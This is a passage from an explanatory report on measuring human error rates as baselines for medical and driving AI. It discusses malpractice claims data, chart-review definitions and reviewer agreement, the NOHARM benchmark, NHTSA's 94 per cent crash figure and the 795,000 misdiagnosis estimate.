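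Other critics argued that the Harvard team had found too much negligence. Anderson (1996), in *An Epidemic of Medical Malpractice*, objected that the team had not matched reviewers to the specialties they judged, and that it counted an injury as negligent if the two physicians' average score reached only "more likely than not". Reviewers also often disagreed about individual patients. Over half of the injuries were minor and healed within a month, and Anderson was not surprised that families did not sue over those. Anderson chaired The Doctors Company, a national malpractice insurer with a stake in the debate over limiting lawsuits.

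The objection about minor injuries makes little difference. When the Utah and Colorado researchers counted only injuries that caused significant or major disability, the chance of a claim rose from 2.5 to 3.8 per cent. Disagreement between reviewers is a more serious problem, but it weakens conclusions about 47 particular claims more than it weakens an overall rate from 30,000 charts, where mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Baker accepts that reviewing a very large sample is a reasonable way to estimate the overall rate conservatively.

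In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) tested the quality of claims on a far larger sample. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. A closed claim is one that the insurer has paid, the patient has dropped or a court has decided. The reviewers had both the insurer's file and the medical records, and spent an average of 1.6 hours per claim.

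| What the reviewers found | Claims | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury due to error | 889 | 653 (73%) | 236 (27%) |
| An injury, but no error | 515 | 145 (28%) | 370 (72%) |
| No injury | 37 | 6 (16%) | 31 (84%) |

The table leaves out 11 claims, most of which alleged only that a doctor had not obtained proper consent. About 63 per cent of the injuries involved an error, compared with the 17 and 22 per cent that involved negligence in the chart studies. Part of the gap arises because the claims reviewers were asked to look for error, which is a broader category than negligence. They also had more evidence. The files included material that had come out during the dispute, and 43 per cent of the claims concerned care outside hospital, where the Harvard reviewers could easily have missed a mistake.

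The reviewers knew which claims the insurers had paid, which could have influenced their judgments. Studdert and colleagues thought this would, if anything, have led the reviewers to find too few errors. They also acknowledge that they chose only four areas of practice (surgery, obstetrics, diagnosis and medication) and that teaching hospitals were over-represented. The 63 per cent figure therefore doesn't describe all American claims.

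Paid claims are a more reliable sign of error than claims in general, because about 80 per cent of them involved one, but counting only paid claims misses more errors. If 1.53 per cent of negligently injured patients claim and insurers pay 73 per cent of the claims with merit, only about one negligent injury in 90 leads to a payment. This estimate is rough because it combines a rate for negligence with a rate for error.

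### Who sues, and for what

The few negligent injuries that lead to claims are not typical. The Utah and Colorado researchers compared 256 people who had made claims over care in Colorado with the 109 patients treated there in the same year who had not.

| | Negligently injured, did not claim | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 60 | 41 |
| Insured by Medicare | 58% | 16% |
| Private or other insurance | 26% | 69% |
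| Typical household income, estimated from postcode | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Minor disability | 47% | 18% |
| Major disability or death | 11% | 29% |

Age, insurance and injury severity were each associated with whether patients claimed, even after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. The odds of not claiming were seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44, although the confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 29.6. They were 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as for the privately insured. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not know which of the 256 claimants had suffered a negligent injury.

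Lawyers' fees probably explain much of this pattern. American malpractice lawyers usually receive about 35 per cent of the payment, and nothing if they lose, so a claim worth $60,000 would bring the lawyer $21,000. In the sample of closed claims, insurers spent an average of $52,521 defending each one, and a patient's lawyer who did a similar amount of work would lose money. A retired patient's claim tends to be worth less than a working patient's because lost earnings make up a large part of many awards, and a shorter life expectancy reduces it further.

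Money is one barrier to making a claim, but some older patients may also not realise that treatment, rather than illness, harmed them. Federal rules also prevented publicly funded legal aid lawyers, often the only lawyers in poor neighbourhoods, from taking most malpractice cases.

Claims that reach an insurer mostly involve serious injuries. Death accounted for 26 per cent of the closed claims and minor physical injury for only 13 per cent. Among all the injuries from treatment in the Harvard study, negligent or not, 14 per cent led to death and 56 per cent were minor. An analyst who relied on claims would therefore think doctors' mistakes far more harmful than they usually are. If an AI system's mistakes were identified by reviewing every case, they would seem milder than the doctors' mistakes even if the two were exactly alike.

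The age pattern can also bias comparisons between doctors and software. Suppose doctors at two clinics make the same number of negligent errors per patient, but one clinic treats mostly people in their thirties and the other mostly people in their eighties. The second clinic will probably have fewer claims. If each clinic used its own claims as the human error baseline for new diagnostic software, the doctors would look better, and the software worse, at the second clinic than at the first.

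### Why cases that reach trial are different again

Only 15 per cent of the closed claims ended in a court verdict, though verdicts are a tempting source of examples because they are public and easy to search. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the classic explanation of why cases that reach a verdict are not a fair sample of disputes.

Both sides in a lawsuit estimate the patient's chance of winning. The patient will not settle for less than the expected award minus the cost of going to trial. The insurer will pay up to the expected award plus its own trial costs. In the simplest version, they go to trial only if no payment satisfies both:

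**(patient's estimate of winning − insurer's estimate) × award > both sides' trial costs**

Suppose the award would be $500,000 and a trial would cost each side $100,000. The case will then go to trial only if the patient's lawyer puts the patient's chance of winning more than 40 percentage points higher than the insurer does. If a surgeon has left an instrument inside a patient, both sides will put that chance near 95 per cent and settle. If the right treatment was debatable, the patient's lawyer might estimate 75 per cent and the insurer 30 per cent, and the case goes to trial. Trials therefore tend to involve borderline conduct, however careful doctors are in general.

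Priest and Klein went further and predicted that the share of trials won by patients, or plaintiffs of any kind, would approach half as the two sides' estimates became more accurate and trials rarer. That prediction has less support than the general argument that tried cases are an unrepresentative sample. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude that the general argument holds under nearly all models of litigation and that a large body of evidence confirms it. Most models other than Priest and Klein's do not support the 50 per cent figure. The economist Steven Shavell showed that any win rate is possible, and Gelbach (2016) shows that this holds even when both sides' beliefs are highly accurate.

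Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Chang found strongly suggestive evidence for it in about half a million observations from Taiwan. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* found that the model fitted four of six types of case.

In the 2006 study of American malpractice claims, patients won 21 per cent of trial verdicts, whereas insurers paid 61 per cent of the claims that ended out of court. The researchers' counts imply that 44 per cent of the tried claims involved an error, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. A plausible reason is that doctors want to protect their reputations as well as their money, so the defence may settle the claims it deserves to lose and fight the others. An analyst who sampled only verdicts would therefore underestimate the share of claims that have merit. Counting only the patients' victories would underestimate it even more, because patients lost most of the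 trials in which reviewers found an error.

### What a claims baseline can forecast

None of this need be a problem for an insurer, which wants to know how many claims it will have to pay and how much they will cost. Past claims are direct evidence of both. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Medical Malpractice Claims* (Lee, Guthrie and Girvan, 2021), a study for the Society of Actuaries, uses them to forecast how AI that helps radiologists read scans might change the number of paid claims over diagnostic errors in New York.

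The researchers began with a federal database of malpractice payments. It does not record doctors' specialties, so they assumed that radiologists accounted for 12 per cent of payments over diagnostic errors, and divided those payments by the number of working radiologists. They then extended the 1996–2016 trend to 2030 to estimate what would have happened without AI.

To add the effect of AI, the actuaries made four assumptions for 2026 onwards. AI would be in use by 85 per cent of radiologists, would apply to 65 per cent of imaging, would affect the 65 per cent of claims that involved a missed or wrong diagnosis rather than a late one, and would reduce errors by 30 per cent where it applied. If doctors remained liable as before, the fall in paid claims would be:

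**0.85 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 10.8 per cent**

The actuaries then changed the law in their model and kept the software the same. If courts treated the AI as a legal person that was liable in the radiologist's place, paid claims against radiologists would fall by 35.9 per cent. If the radiologist and the other parties split the liability equally, they would fall by 23.3 per cent.

The largest of these falls, 35.9 per cent, doesn't depend on the AI being accurate. When liability passes entirely to the AI, every affected claim leaves the radiologists' record, so the 30 per cent reduction in errors no longer affects the forecast. The forecast would be the same even if the software made as many mistakes as the radiologists, or more. A hospital that treated paid claims as errors would conclude that diagnosis had become more than a third safer, even though the fall came from patients claiming against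 someone else.

Lee and colleagues took the 30 per cent reduction from studies and regulatory summaries that compared AI with radiologists on medical images, not from claims. The estimated reduction in missed findings in those sources ranged from 13 to 60 per cent. Some of the estimates are doubtful because, for four approved products, the actuaries subtracted the area under the curve from 1 and treated the remainder as the share of diseases missed. The area under the curve measures how reliably a program scores diseased patients above healthy ones, and it can't be converted into a miss rate that way. The forecast fall in claims ranges from 3.6 per cent, if errors fall by 10 per cent, to 21.5 per cent, if they fall by 60 per cent.

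The actuaries also assumed that claims would fall in proportion to errors, but noted that they might not. The screening-test argument is a reason to doubt this assumption, though less so for paid claims. If about 80 per cent of paid claims involve an error and the rest continue as before, the first forecast drops from 10.8 to about 8.6 per cent.

Paid claims can fall for other reasons as well. The actuaries cite earlier research in which the share of American radiologists with a paid claim each year fell by about a quarter, from 1.9 per cent in 2003–2008 to 1.4 per cent in 2009–2014. Yet *In From the Cold* (Studdert and Mello, 2019), which reviewed two decades of efforts to make care safer, found that rates of medical injury had declined only slightly or not at all. Some hospitals had begun to compensate patients without waiting for a written claim, and some insurers settled in the hospital's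 name, which kept the payment out of the federal database. Several states had also limited damages or the time allowed for suing.

Comparing paid claims before and after new software arrived in those years could have made the software appear to cause a decline that was already under way. The actuaries avoided this by including the decline in their forecast for a scenario without AI. Payment delays would also have confused the comparison, because claims took an average of five years from injury to closure. Those paid in the first years after the software arrived would mostly have concerned earlier care.

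Lawsuits would be no better a measure of AI's errors than of doctors' errors. In 2021, Lee and colleagues reported no major case with evidence of negligence by AI in radiology. Counting errors by lawsuits would therefore have given the software an error rate of zero, even though the studies they reviewed had measured many missed findings.

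## How does the definition of an error change the human rate?

Researchers who read patients' charts can count mistakes that never led to a lawsuit, but they must first decide what a mistake is. In 2026 a Swiss team reported diagnostic errors in 15 per cent of medical inpatients. The Harvard team had found negligent injuries in 1 per cent of New York hospital stays. The two teams studied different patients almost four decades apart, and they also used different definitions of a mistake.

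### One missed cancer under four definitions

In one of the Harvard team's examples from *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), a middle-aged man saw his doctor about rectal bleeding. The doctor examined only the lowest part of the bowel, found nothing, and reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, after he had lost 14 kg, a hospital found colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers judged that a proper investigation might have found the cancer while it was still curable.

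His case fits all four of the usual categories, but different records would count it under each.

| Category | What it requires | Why the case fits | Record that could count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error | A missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis | The diagnosis came 22 months late | A review of the clinic's charts |
| Adverse event | An injury caused by care, not disease | The cancer spread during the delay | A review of hospital charts, or an incident report if staff filed one |
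| Preventable adverse event | An adverse event that better care could have avoided | A fuller examination might have found the cancer in time | A chart review that also judges preventability |
| Negligence | Care below the expected standard | Reviewers judged the investigation substandard | The Harvard review, or a malpractice claim if he sued |

If the tumour had grown so slowly that the delay made no difference, the man would have suffered a diagnostic error but no adverse event. The Harvard team would have left him out however careless his doctor had been, because it counted negligence only when it injured someone. If the delay had harmed him but the doctor had missed a sign that many competent doctors miss, the injury might have been preventable but not caused by negligence.

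If a thorough examination does not reveal a tumour, whether the doctor made an error depends on the definition. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition under which later information decides whether a diagnosis was missed, delayed or wrong, so the hidden tumour would count as an error. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 15 per cent figure, counted only missed opportunities to make a correct and timely diagnosis. The hidden tumour would not count there, because the doctor had no opportunity to diagnose it.

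The period under review also affects the rate. The Harvard team included injuries from earlier outpatient care if a hospital discovered them during the sampled stay, and these made up 19 per cent of the negligent injuries it identified. Marx and colleagues reviewed only the stay on the medical ward and the emergency visit before it, so they would have recorded no error for the man with colon cancer. The hospital's incident system would probably have had no record of one either.

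### What different definitions do to the rate

Marx and colleagues reviewed the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them. Of those 52, 43 were harmed, though the mildest category of harm included inconvenience. Five suffered major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a threat to life. The error rate is therefore 15.0, 12.4 or 1.4 per cent, depending on how much harm an error must do to count. The 52 patients had 61 errors, so counting errors rather than patients gives a rate of 17.6 per 100 patients.

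Ackfeld and colleagues described their own results as diagnostic discrepancies rather than diagnostic errors. In 52 of 515 patients, the emergency department's diagnosis differed from the one the patient had on leaving the medical ward. Such a difference need not be anyone's fault. For example, an emergency doctor may reasonably diagnose pneumonia in a patient whose later scan reveals a blood clot in the lung.

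The measure still involved some judgment, because the researchers did not count a changed diagnosis if the emergency doctor could not reasonably have identified the right one at the time. If software had to match the discharge diagnosis without that allowance, it would look worse than equally accurate doctors. The measure also leaves out any error that the emergency department and the ward both made, since the two diagnoses would then agree.

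| What counts | Patients | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed opportunity for a correct, timely diagnosis | Swiss medical inpatients | 15.0% | Marx and colleagues |
| The same, with major harm | Swiss medical inpatients | 1.4% | Marx and colleagues |
| Emergency and discharge diagnoses differ | Swiss emergency patients admitted to a medical ward | 10.1% | Ackfeld and colleagues |
| Diagnostic error | American emergency patients | 1 in 18 (5.6%) | Meta-analysis cited by Ackfeld and colleagues |
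| Diagnostic error that injured the patient | American emergency patients | 1 in 50 (2.0%) | The same meta-analysis |
| Diagnostic error that caused death or serious disability | American emergency patients | 1 in 350 (0.3%) | The same meta-analysis |
| Any injury from care | New York hospital patients | 3.7% | Brennan and colleagues |
| Negligent injury | New York hospital patients | 1.0% | Brennan and colleagues |

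Definitions don't explain every gap in the table. The Harvard team counted an injury only if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. By that standard, care of all kinds injured 3.7 per cent of New York patients, while about 10 per cent of the Swiss patients suffered roughly comparable harm from diagnostic errors alone. The Swiss patients had a median age of 73 and were all on medical wards, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The Harvard team's initial screening of charts probably missed some injuries, which might also account for some of it.

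### When reviewers disagree

Physicians who read the same chart often reach different conclusions. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

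The Harvard team tested its judgments by having a second group of reviewers reread 318 suspicious charts from two hospitals. One group found negligence in 13 charts and the other in 16, but only 4 charts were on both lists. The groups still agreed on 93.4 per cent of charts, because in most of them neither group found negligence. Chance alone would have produced agreement on 91.3 per cent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore (0.934 − 0.913) ÷ (1 − 0.913), or 0.24.

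| What physicians judged | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care was negligent | 0.24 | Brennan and colleagues |
| Whether a clinician in Nairobi had made an error | 0.26 | Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* |
| Whether doctors missed an opportunity to diagnose | 0.43 | Marx and colleagues |
| Whether care injured the patient | 0.61 | Brennan and colleagues |
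| Whether two diagnoses were discrepant | 0.75 | Ackfeld and colleagues |

Reviewers seem to agree more when they compare two written diagnoses than when they judge whether a doctor should have done better. A caveat to the 0.75 figure is that two experts independently assessed only the 134 cases that the lead investigator found uncertain. That investigator classified the other 381 alone.

When reviewers disagree this much, the rule for settling disputes between them can change the error rate more than any real difference in care. The Harvard recheck and the Swiss inpatient study both include enough detail to calculate the rate under several rules.

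| Rule | Negligence in the Harvard recheck | Diagnostic error among Swiss inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Count only cases on which both reviews agreed | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Use one review alone | 4.1% or 5.0% | – |
| Discuss disputed cases and decide | – | 15.0% |
| Count every disputed case as well | 7.9% | 19.0% |

Most of the Swiss errors were disputed at first. The two reviewers independently agreed on 18 errors and disagreed on another 48 cases, 32 of which they and their senior colleagues later classified as errors. (These figures add up to 50, but the published total is 52.) If researchers counted only the agreed errors for doctors, but both the agreed errors and all the disputed cases for an AI system, an equally accurate AI would appear to make 3.7 times as many errors.

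Counting an error when a majority of reviewers see it usually gives a rate between those produced by requiring unanimity and by accepting one reviewer's judgment. For example, three physicians might read the same 100 charts. All three see an error in 4 charts, only two see an error in another 6, and only one sees an error in another 15. The error rate is 4 per cent if the verdict must be unanimous, 10 per cent if a majority is enough and 25 per cent if one physician can decide.

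The Harvard team's "more likely than not" rule required the two physicians' confidence scores to average at least 4 on a six-point scale. Scores of 6 and 2 would count, even though one physician was doubtful, but scores of 4 and 3 would not. Such a rule can also distort the total number of errors. Suppose reviewers think there is a 40 per cent chance of error in each of 20 charts and a 60 per cent chance in each of 10 others. The rule gives a total of 10 errors, but the expected number is 14 if the reviewers' probabilities are right. Where errors are rare, charts with weak signs of error probably outnumber those with strong signs, so the rule would tend to give too low a rate.

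Brennan and colleagues argued that their overall rate was sound because the two groups of reviewers had found similar totals, even though the groups mostly picked different charts. The similar totals suggest that neither group was much stricter than the other. But the same researchers had trained both groups, so both could have been too strict or too lenient.

### Judging care after the outcome is known

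Reviewers usually know what happened to the patient, which can make an error seem more obvious than it was. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. If a headache turned out to be a brain haemorrhage, a reviewer may see warning signs in notes that would have looked ordinary at the time. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the doctor knew when making it.

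Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested outcome bias in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points with the opposite change.

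That experiment makes one of the Harvard results hard to interpret. Reviewers blamed negligence for 22 per cent of the injuries that healed within a month but for 51 per cent of the deaths. Worse care may well cause worse injuries, but reviewers may also have been more willing to find fault when the patient had died.

Marx and colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by reading each record in chronological order, starting with what doctors knew at admission, but their reviewers could still see the later notes and discharge letters. Any remaining bias would raise the doctors' measured error rate and make an AI system look better by comparison if researchers judged it without knowing how its patients fared.

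### How researchers mark an AI

Researchers often test AI systems with something closer to an exam. One of the most detailed is NOHARM, a benchmark designed to measure how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient if a doctor followed it as a complete plan (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, *First, do NOHARM*, 2025).

The researchers selected 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford with questions, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case to test whether irrelevant changes affected the advice. Eight AI models suggested good and bad ways to handle each case, and physicians and software condensed these suggestions into 4,249 possible actions.

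Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a plan should include the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians independently gave the action the most extreme rating. A language model checks each AI system's written plan against the resulting rubric.

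In the July 2026 version, the 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools in the main comparison made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing in every case, which could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of them. The worst system had about a third less potential for severe harm than inaction, and the best had about 92 per cent less. Inaction is a useful reference point but not a human error baseline, because doctors seldom respond to a difficult case by doing nothing.

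The marking makes the AI look worse in some ways and better in others. The marker is strict about omissions and often penalises a plan that implies an action without stating it. Many omissions concern advice to the patient or follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might add without being told. The unanimity rule makes the AI look better, because it downgrades an error if even one physician considered it less than severe.

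The marking is at least consistent. Physicians who checked whether plans included particular actions agreed with one another (kappa 0.78), and the language model agreed with them about equally well. But their task was easier than reviewing a chart, because the experts who wrote the rubric had already decided whether a plan should include an action such as a blood test.

Wu and colleagues gave the same cases to 101 American generalist physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six. Access to an AI assistant improved the physicians' scores, but they still scored below the leading AI models working alone. The physicians' scores are a much better human baseline for the benchmark than anything from court files, because the physicians and the models had the same cases and the same marker. But they do not represent ordinary practice, because primary care doctors had found these cases difficult enough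 to ask a specialist, and the physicians in the study wrote plans for patients they would never meet.

### Why a benchmark rate cannot be compared with a claims rate

A mistake can count as an error on a benchmark even if no patient is injured or sues. Suppose doctors handle 1,000 consultations like those in NOHARM and make a severe error, by its rubric, in 200 of them. If one in ten of those errors injures the patient and reviewers would call half of the injuries negligent, there would be 10 negligent injuries. In the New York sample, 2.9 per cent of negligently injured patients made a claim, and at that rate the 200 severe errors would lead to about 0.3 claims.

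| What is counted | Number per 1,000 consultations |
|---|---|
| Plans with a severe error | 200 |
| Patients injured | 20 |
| Patients injured by negligence | 10 |
| Claims from those patients | 0.3 |

The claims rate is 0.03 per cent, so an AI with NOHARM's lowest rate of 2.9 per cent would appear about 100 times as dangerous as the doctors. Under the same rubric, the doctors would have made about seven times as many severe errors as the AI. The assumptions about injury and negligence are invented, but the two rates would still measure different things under more realistic ones.

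Press reports can lead readers to make the comparison. The news site PPC Land wrote about an earlier version of NOHARM, reporting that models gave severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2 per cent "of medical cases" and that the worst models exceeded 40 severe errors per 100 cases. Both figures can be true because one plan can contain several errors. Neither is the share of ordinary medical visits that would go wrong, and Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe the selected cases, not real-world clinical events.

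### Where the 94 per cent figure came from

In driving, the best-known figure for human error also depends on a definition. Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA sent investigators to crash scenes to find out what happened just before impact. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had been sent, the police were still there and a light passenger vehicle needed towing. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), the investigators usually chose one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. It was often the last failure in a chain.

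NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent, and identified none in the rest. The agency warned that a critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault.

The agency's examples show why the warning matters. In one crash, a pickup truck with almost bald rear tyres lost its grip on a wet, uphill road while overtaking. Investigators recorded the tyres and the rain as associated factors, but coded the critical reason as the driver going too fast for the conditions. In another, glare from oncoming headlights hid a car from a driver who was turning left, and the critical reason was that the driver misjudged the gap. Investigators did sometimes assign the critical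 reason to something other than the driver. When a woman drove past a stop sign that leaves had completely covered, they assigned it to the road.

Investigators who choose the last failure before a crash are most likely to name the driver, because drivers are usually the last to have a chance to avoid it. Either better tyres or a slower driver might have prevented the pickup crash. If investigators had recorded everything that could have prevented each crash, the shares for drivers, vehicles and roads could have added up to far more than 100 per cent. They also judged vehicles mainly from the outside, so they had little chance of finding hidden mechanical faults. Even so, a Maine resident cited NHTSA's 94 and 2 per cent figures in testimony against vehicle safety inspections.

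The claim that people cause about nine crashes in ten is older than this survey. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Smith (2013) traced similar claims to sources that include a 1979 study, and wrote that human error causes some 90 per cent of crashes "at least in part". Officials promoting automated cars often dropped that qualification. On a web page quoted by Vice, NHTSA said that 94 per cent of serious crashes "are due to human error" and that the cars' potential to save lives rests on this. An NHTSA official told Congress much the same in 2017, according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020).

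Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, called the continued use of the 94 percent figure "dangerous", according to Transport Topics's *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days of her criticism, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

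Even if drivers really did cause 94 per cent of crashes, that figure would be a share of crashes, not an error rate, because it doesn't account for how much people drive. Suppose one group of drivers has 2 crashes per million miles and another has 20, and investigators blame the driver in 94 per cent of the crashes in each group. The second group crashes ten times as often per mile, but the share is the same.

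The 94 per cent figure also does not measure how many crashes automation would prevent. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 94 of them caused by drivers. An automated fleet covering the same distance avoids 70 per cent of those 94, avoids none of the other 6 and causes 15 new crashes through faults of its own. It has about 49 crashes, a reduction of 51 per cent rather than 94. Smith similarly argues that automation moves some errors from the driver to the designer. The reduction could also exceed 94 per cent, since an automated car might notice a failing brake or slow down for ice that a person would not see.

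The 68 per cent reduction that IIHS reported for Waymo, by contrast, comes from a comparison of crashes per mile in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It therefore includes any new crashes that automation caused and does not depend on who was to blame for human drivers' crashes.

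## Can national estimates of misdiagnosis serve as a baseline for medical AI?

Misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables an estimated 795,000 Americans a year, and people who propose AI as a remedy often begin with this figure. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) quotes it and then describes proposals to use large language models for triage, diagnosis and second opinions "against this baseline".

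The figure comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which estimates how many people are harmed across the country in a year. A human error baseline is a rate, so whether this estimate can stand in for one depends on how the team calculated it.

### How the team reached 795,000

The team estimated the number of people harmed rather than counting them, and started with malpractice claims, which it used to choose the diseases to study. *Serious misdiagnosis-related harms in malpractice claims* (Newman-Toker, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 55,377 closed cases and found 7,379 in which a diagnostic error had led to death or serious permanent disability. Vascular events (such as strokes and heart attacks), infections and cancers made up 74.1 per cent of these cases. The team called these groups the "Big Three" and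 listed the five most common diseases in each.

For these 15 diseases, the rates of missed or late diagnosis in the final estimate came from 47 clinical studies of 942,916 patients, not from malpractice claims. Few such studies recorded what happened to the patients after the error, so the team used five general studies of diagnostic error, in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8 per cent) had caused death or serious permanent disability.

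A missed tear in the aorta is more likely to kill than missed pneumonia, so one harm rate could not fit every disease. Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms*, adjusted it with severity weights, based on how often malpractice claims for each disease involved serious harm. Finally, hospital discharge records and cancer registries supplied the number of new cases, 13.7 million a year for the Big Three. For each disease, the calculation was:

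**serious harms = new cases × share missed or diagnosed late × 30.8% × severity weight**

For stroke, the calculation is 952,000 cases × 17.5 per cent × 30.8 per cent × a weight of about 1.83 (implied by the published figures), which gives about 94,000 people.

The estimate for the Big Three disease groups was 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8 per cent of serious harms from diagnostic error to these groups, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

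| Part of the total | Serious harms a year | Source of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 listed diseases | 403,000 | Studies of each disease |
| Other vascular events, infections and cancers | 200,000 | Average of the five listed diseases in the same group |
| All other diseases | 192,000 | None; added by dividing by 0.758 |
| Total | 795,000 | |

About half of the total therefore comes from diseases for which the team had no error rate.

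Newman-Toker and colleagues give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, based on simulations that varied the case numbers and rates. They appear to have treated 0.758 as exact, because dividing the two ends of the Big Three range (454,000 and 776,000) by 0.758 gives almost the same limits. But 0.758 is an estimate. According to a correction by Newman-Toker, Schaffer and colleagues (2020), it represents 157 of 207 errors from two studies, both surveys in which physicians described mistakes. With a sample of 207, chance variation alone could put the total anywhere from about 740,000 to 860,000.

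The choice of which hospital diagnoses to count matters more. American hospitals list several diagnoses for each stay, and the main estimate included a vascular event or infection if it was listed first or second. Counting only the first, or principal, diagnosis lowered the total to 549,000, below the bottom of the plausible range.

### Does the total depend on malpractice claims?

Very few negligent injuries lead to a claim, and those that do are not typical, so any influence of claims on the total would make it less reliable. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) accept in their appendix that claims may have distorted the ranking of individual diseases, but argue that the grand total is "mathematically fully independent" of claims.

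Heart attacks and strokes illustrate the distortion. The two are about equally common, and doctors miss strokes roughly ten times as often, yet strokes lead to only about 1.5 times as many claims. The gap is smaller still in the 2019 claims study, which had 424 serious stroke cases and 367 serious heart attack cases. The appendix suggests that doctors may be held to a higher legal standard for diagnosing heart attacks than strokes.

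According to the 2023 estimates, missed strokes seriously harm 94,000 people a year and missed heart attacks 10,000. If these estimates are right, a patient harmed by a missed heart attack was about eight times as likely to appear in the claims data as one harmed by a missed stroke. Software exactly as accurate as doctors would then look far worse on strokes than on heart attacks when compared with a claims baseline.

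Cancer, for example, accounted for 38 per cent of the serious cases in the claims study but 26 per cent in the physician surveys. Newman-Toker and colleagues suggest that negligence is easier to prove when an old scan shows the tumour that a doctor missed.

The argument for independence holds for the severity weights, because the total can be calculated without them. The team estimated 1.514 million missed or late diagnoses in the Big Three disease groups. In clinical studies, those groups accounted for 58.5 per cent of diagnostic errors, which implies 2.59 million errors across all dangerous diseases. If 30.8 per cent of those errors cause serious harm, the total is 796,000. The weights change how the harm is divided among diseases but leave the total almost unchanged.

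The list of diseases is harder to defend as independent of the claims data. Appendicitis ranked sixth among infections in those data, so the team did not look for its error rate. According to the paper's appendix, doctors miss it no more than about 5 per cent of the time. But the team counted it among "other infections" and gave that group the 10.4 per cent average of the five listed infections. If doctors missed the unlisted vascular events, infections and cancers half as often as the team assumed, and the harm per missed case stayed the same, the estimated total would fall to about 664,000.

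Claims also affected the number of cases. The team left out diagnosis codes that never appeared in the claims data, to avoid counting diseases unlikely to cause serious harm. Excluding those codes would lower the total. The biases of claims therefore affect the total as well, though less than they affect the ranking.

### What critics have said, and the reply

In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) focus on the 30.8 per cent used in every calculation. They point out that two of the five studies behind it were surveys asking physicians to recall an error. People tend to remember errors that did serious damage, so the surveys probably overstate the harm per error. Two others reviewed charts that contained warning signs of harm, which also tends to raise the estimate. The fifth used voluntary incident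 reports and probably understates the harm per error.

These estimates don't show how many patients would have escaped harm with the right diagnosis. Some strokes disable people even when doctors recognise them at once. Separating the harm caused by the error from the harm caused by the disease would require a control group of similar patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly, and Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer to say that errors "contributed to" harm. They also think the 549,000 figure is probably closer to the truth, because a disease that killed or disabled a patient would usually be the principal diagnosis, and because payment rules encourage American hospitals to list extra diagnoses. They still regard half a million seriously harmed patients as a problem that demands action.

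Error rates for five of the 15 diseases came from an earlier review by some of the same researchers, to which emergency doctors had objected. In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study*, Pines (2022) recounts telling the researchers, as a peer reviewer, that the review's national estimates had "a fatal flaw" and should be removed. Pines argued that pooling studies from different countries and periods that define errors differently makes little sense.

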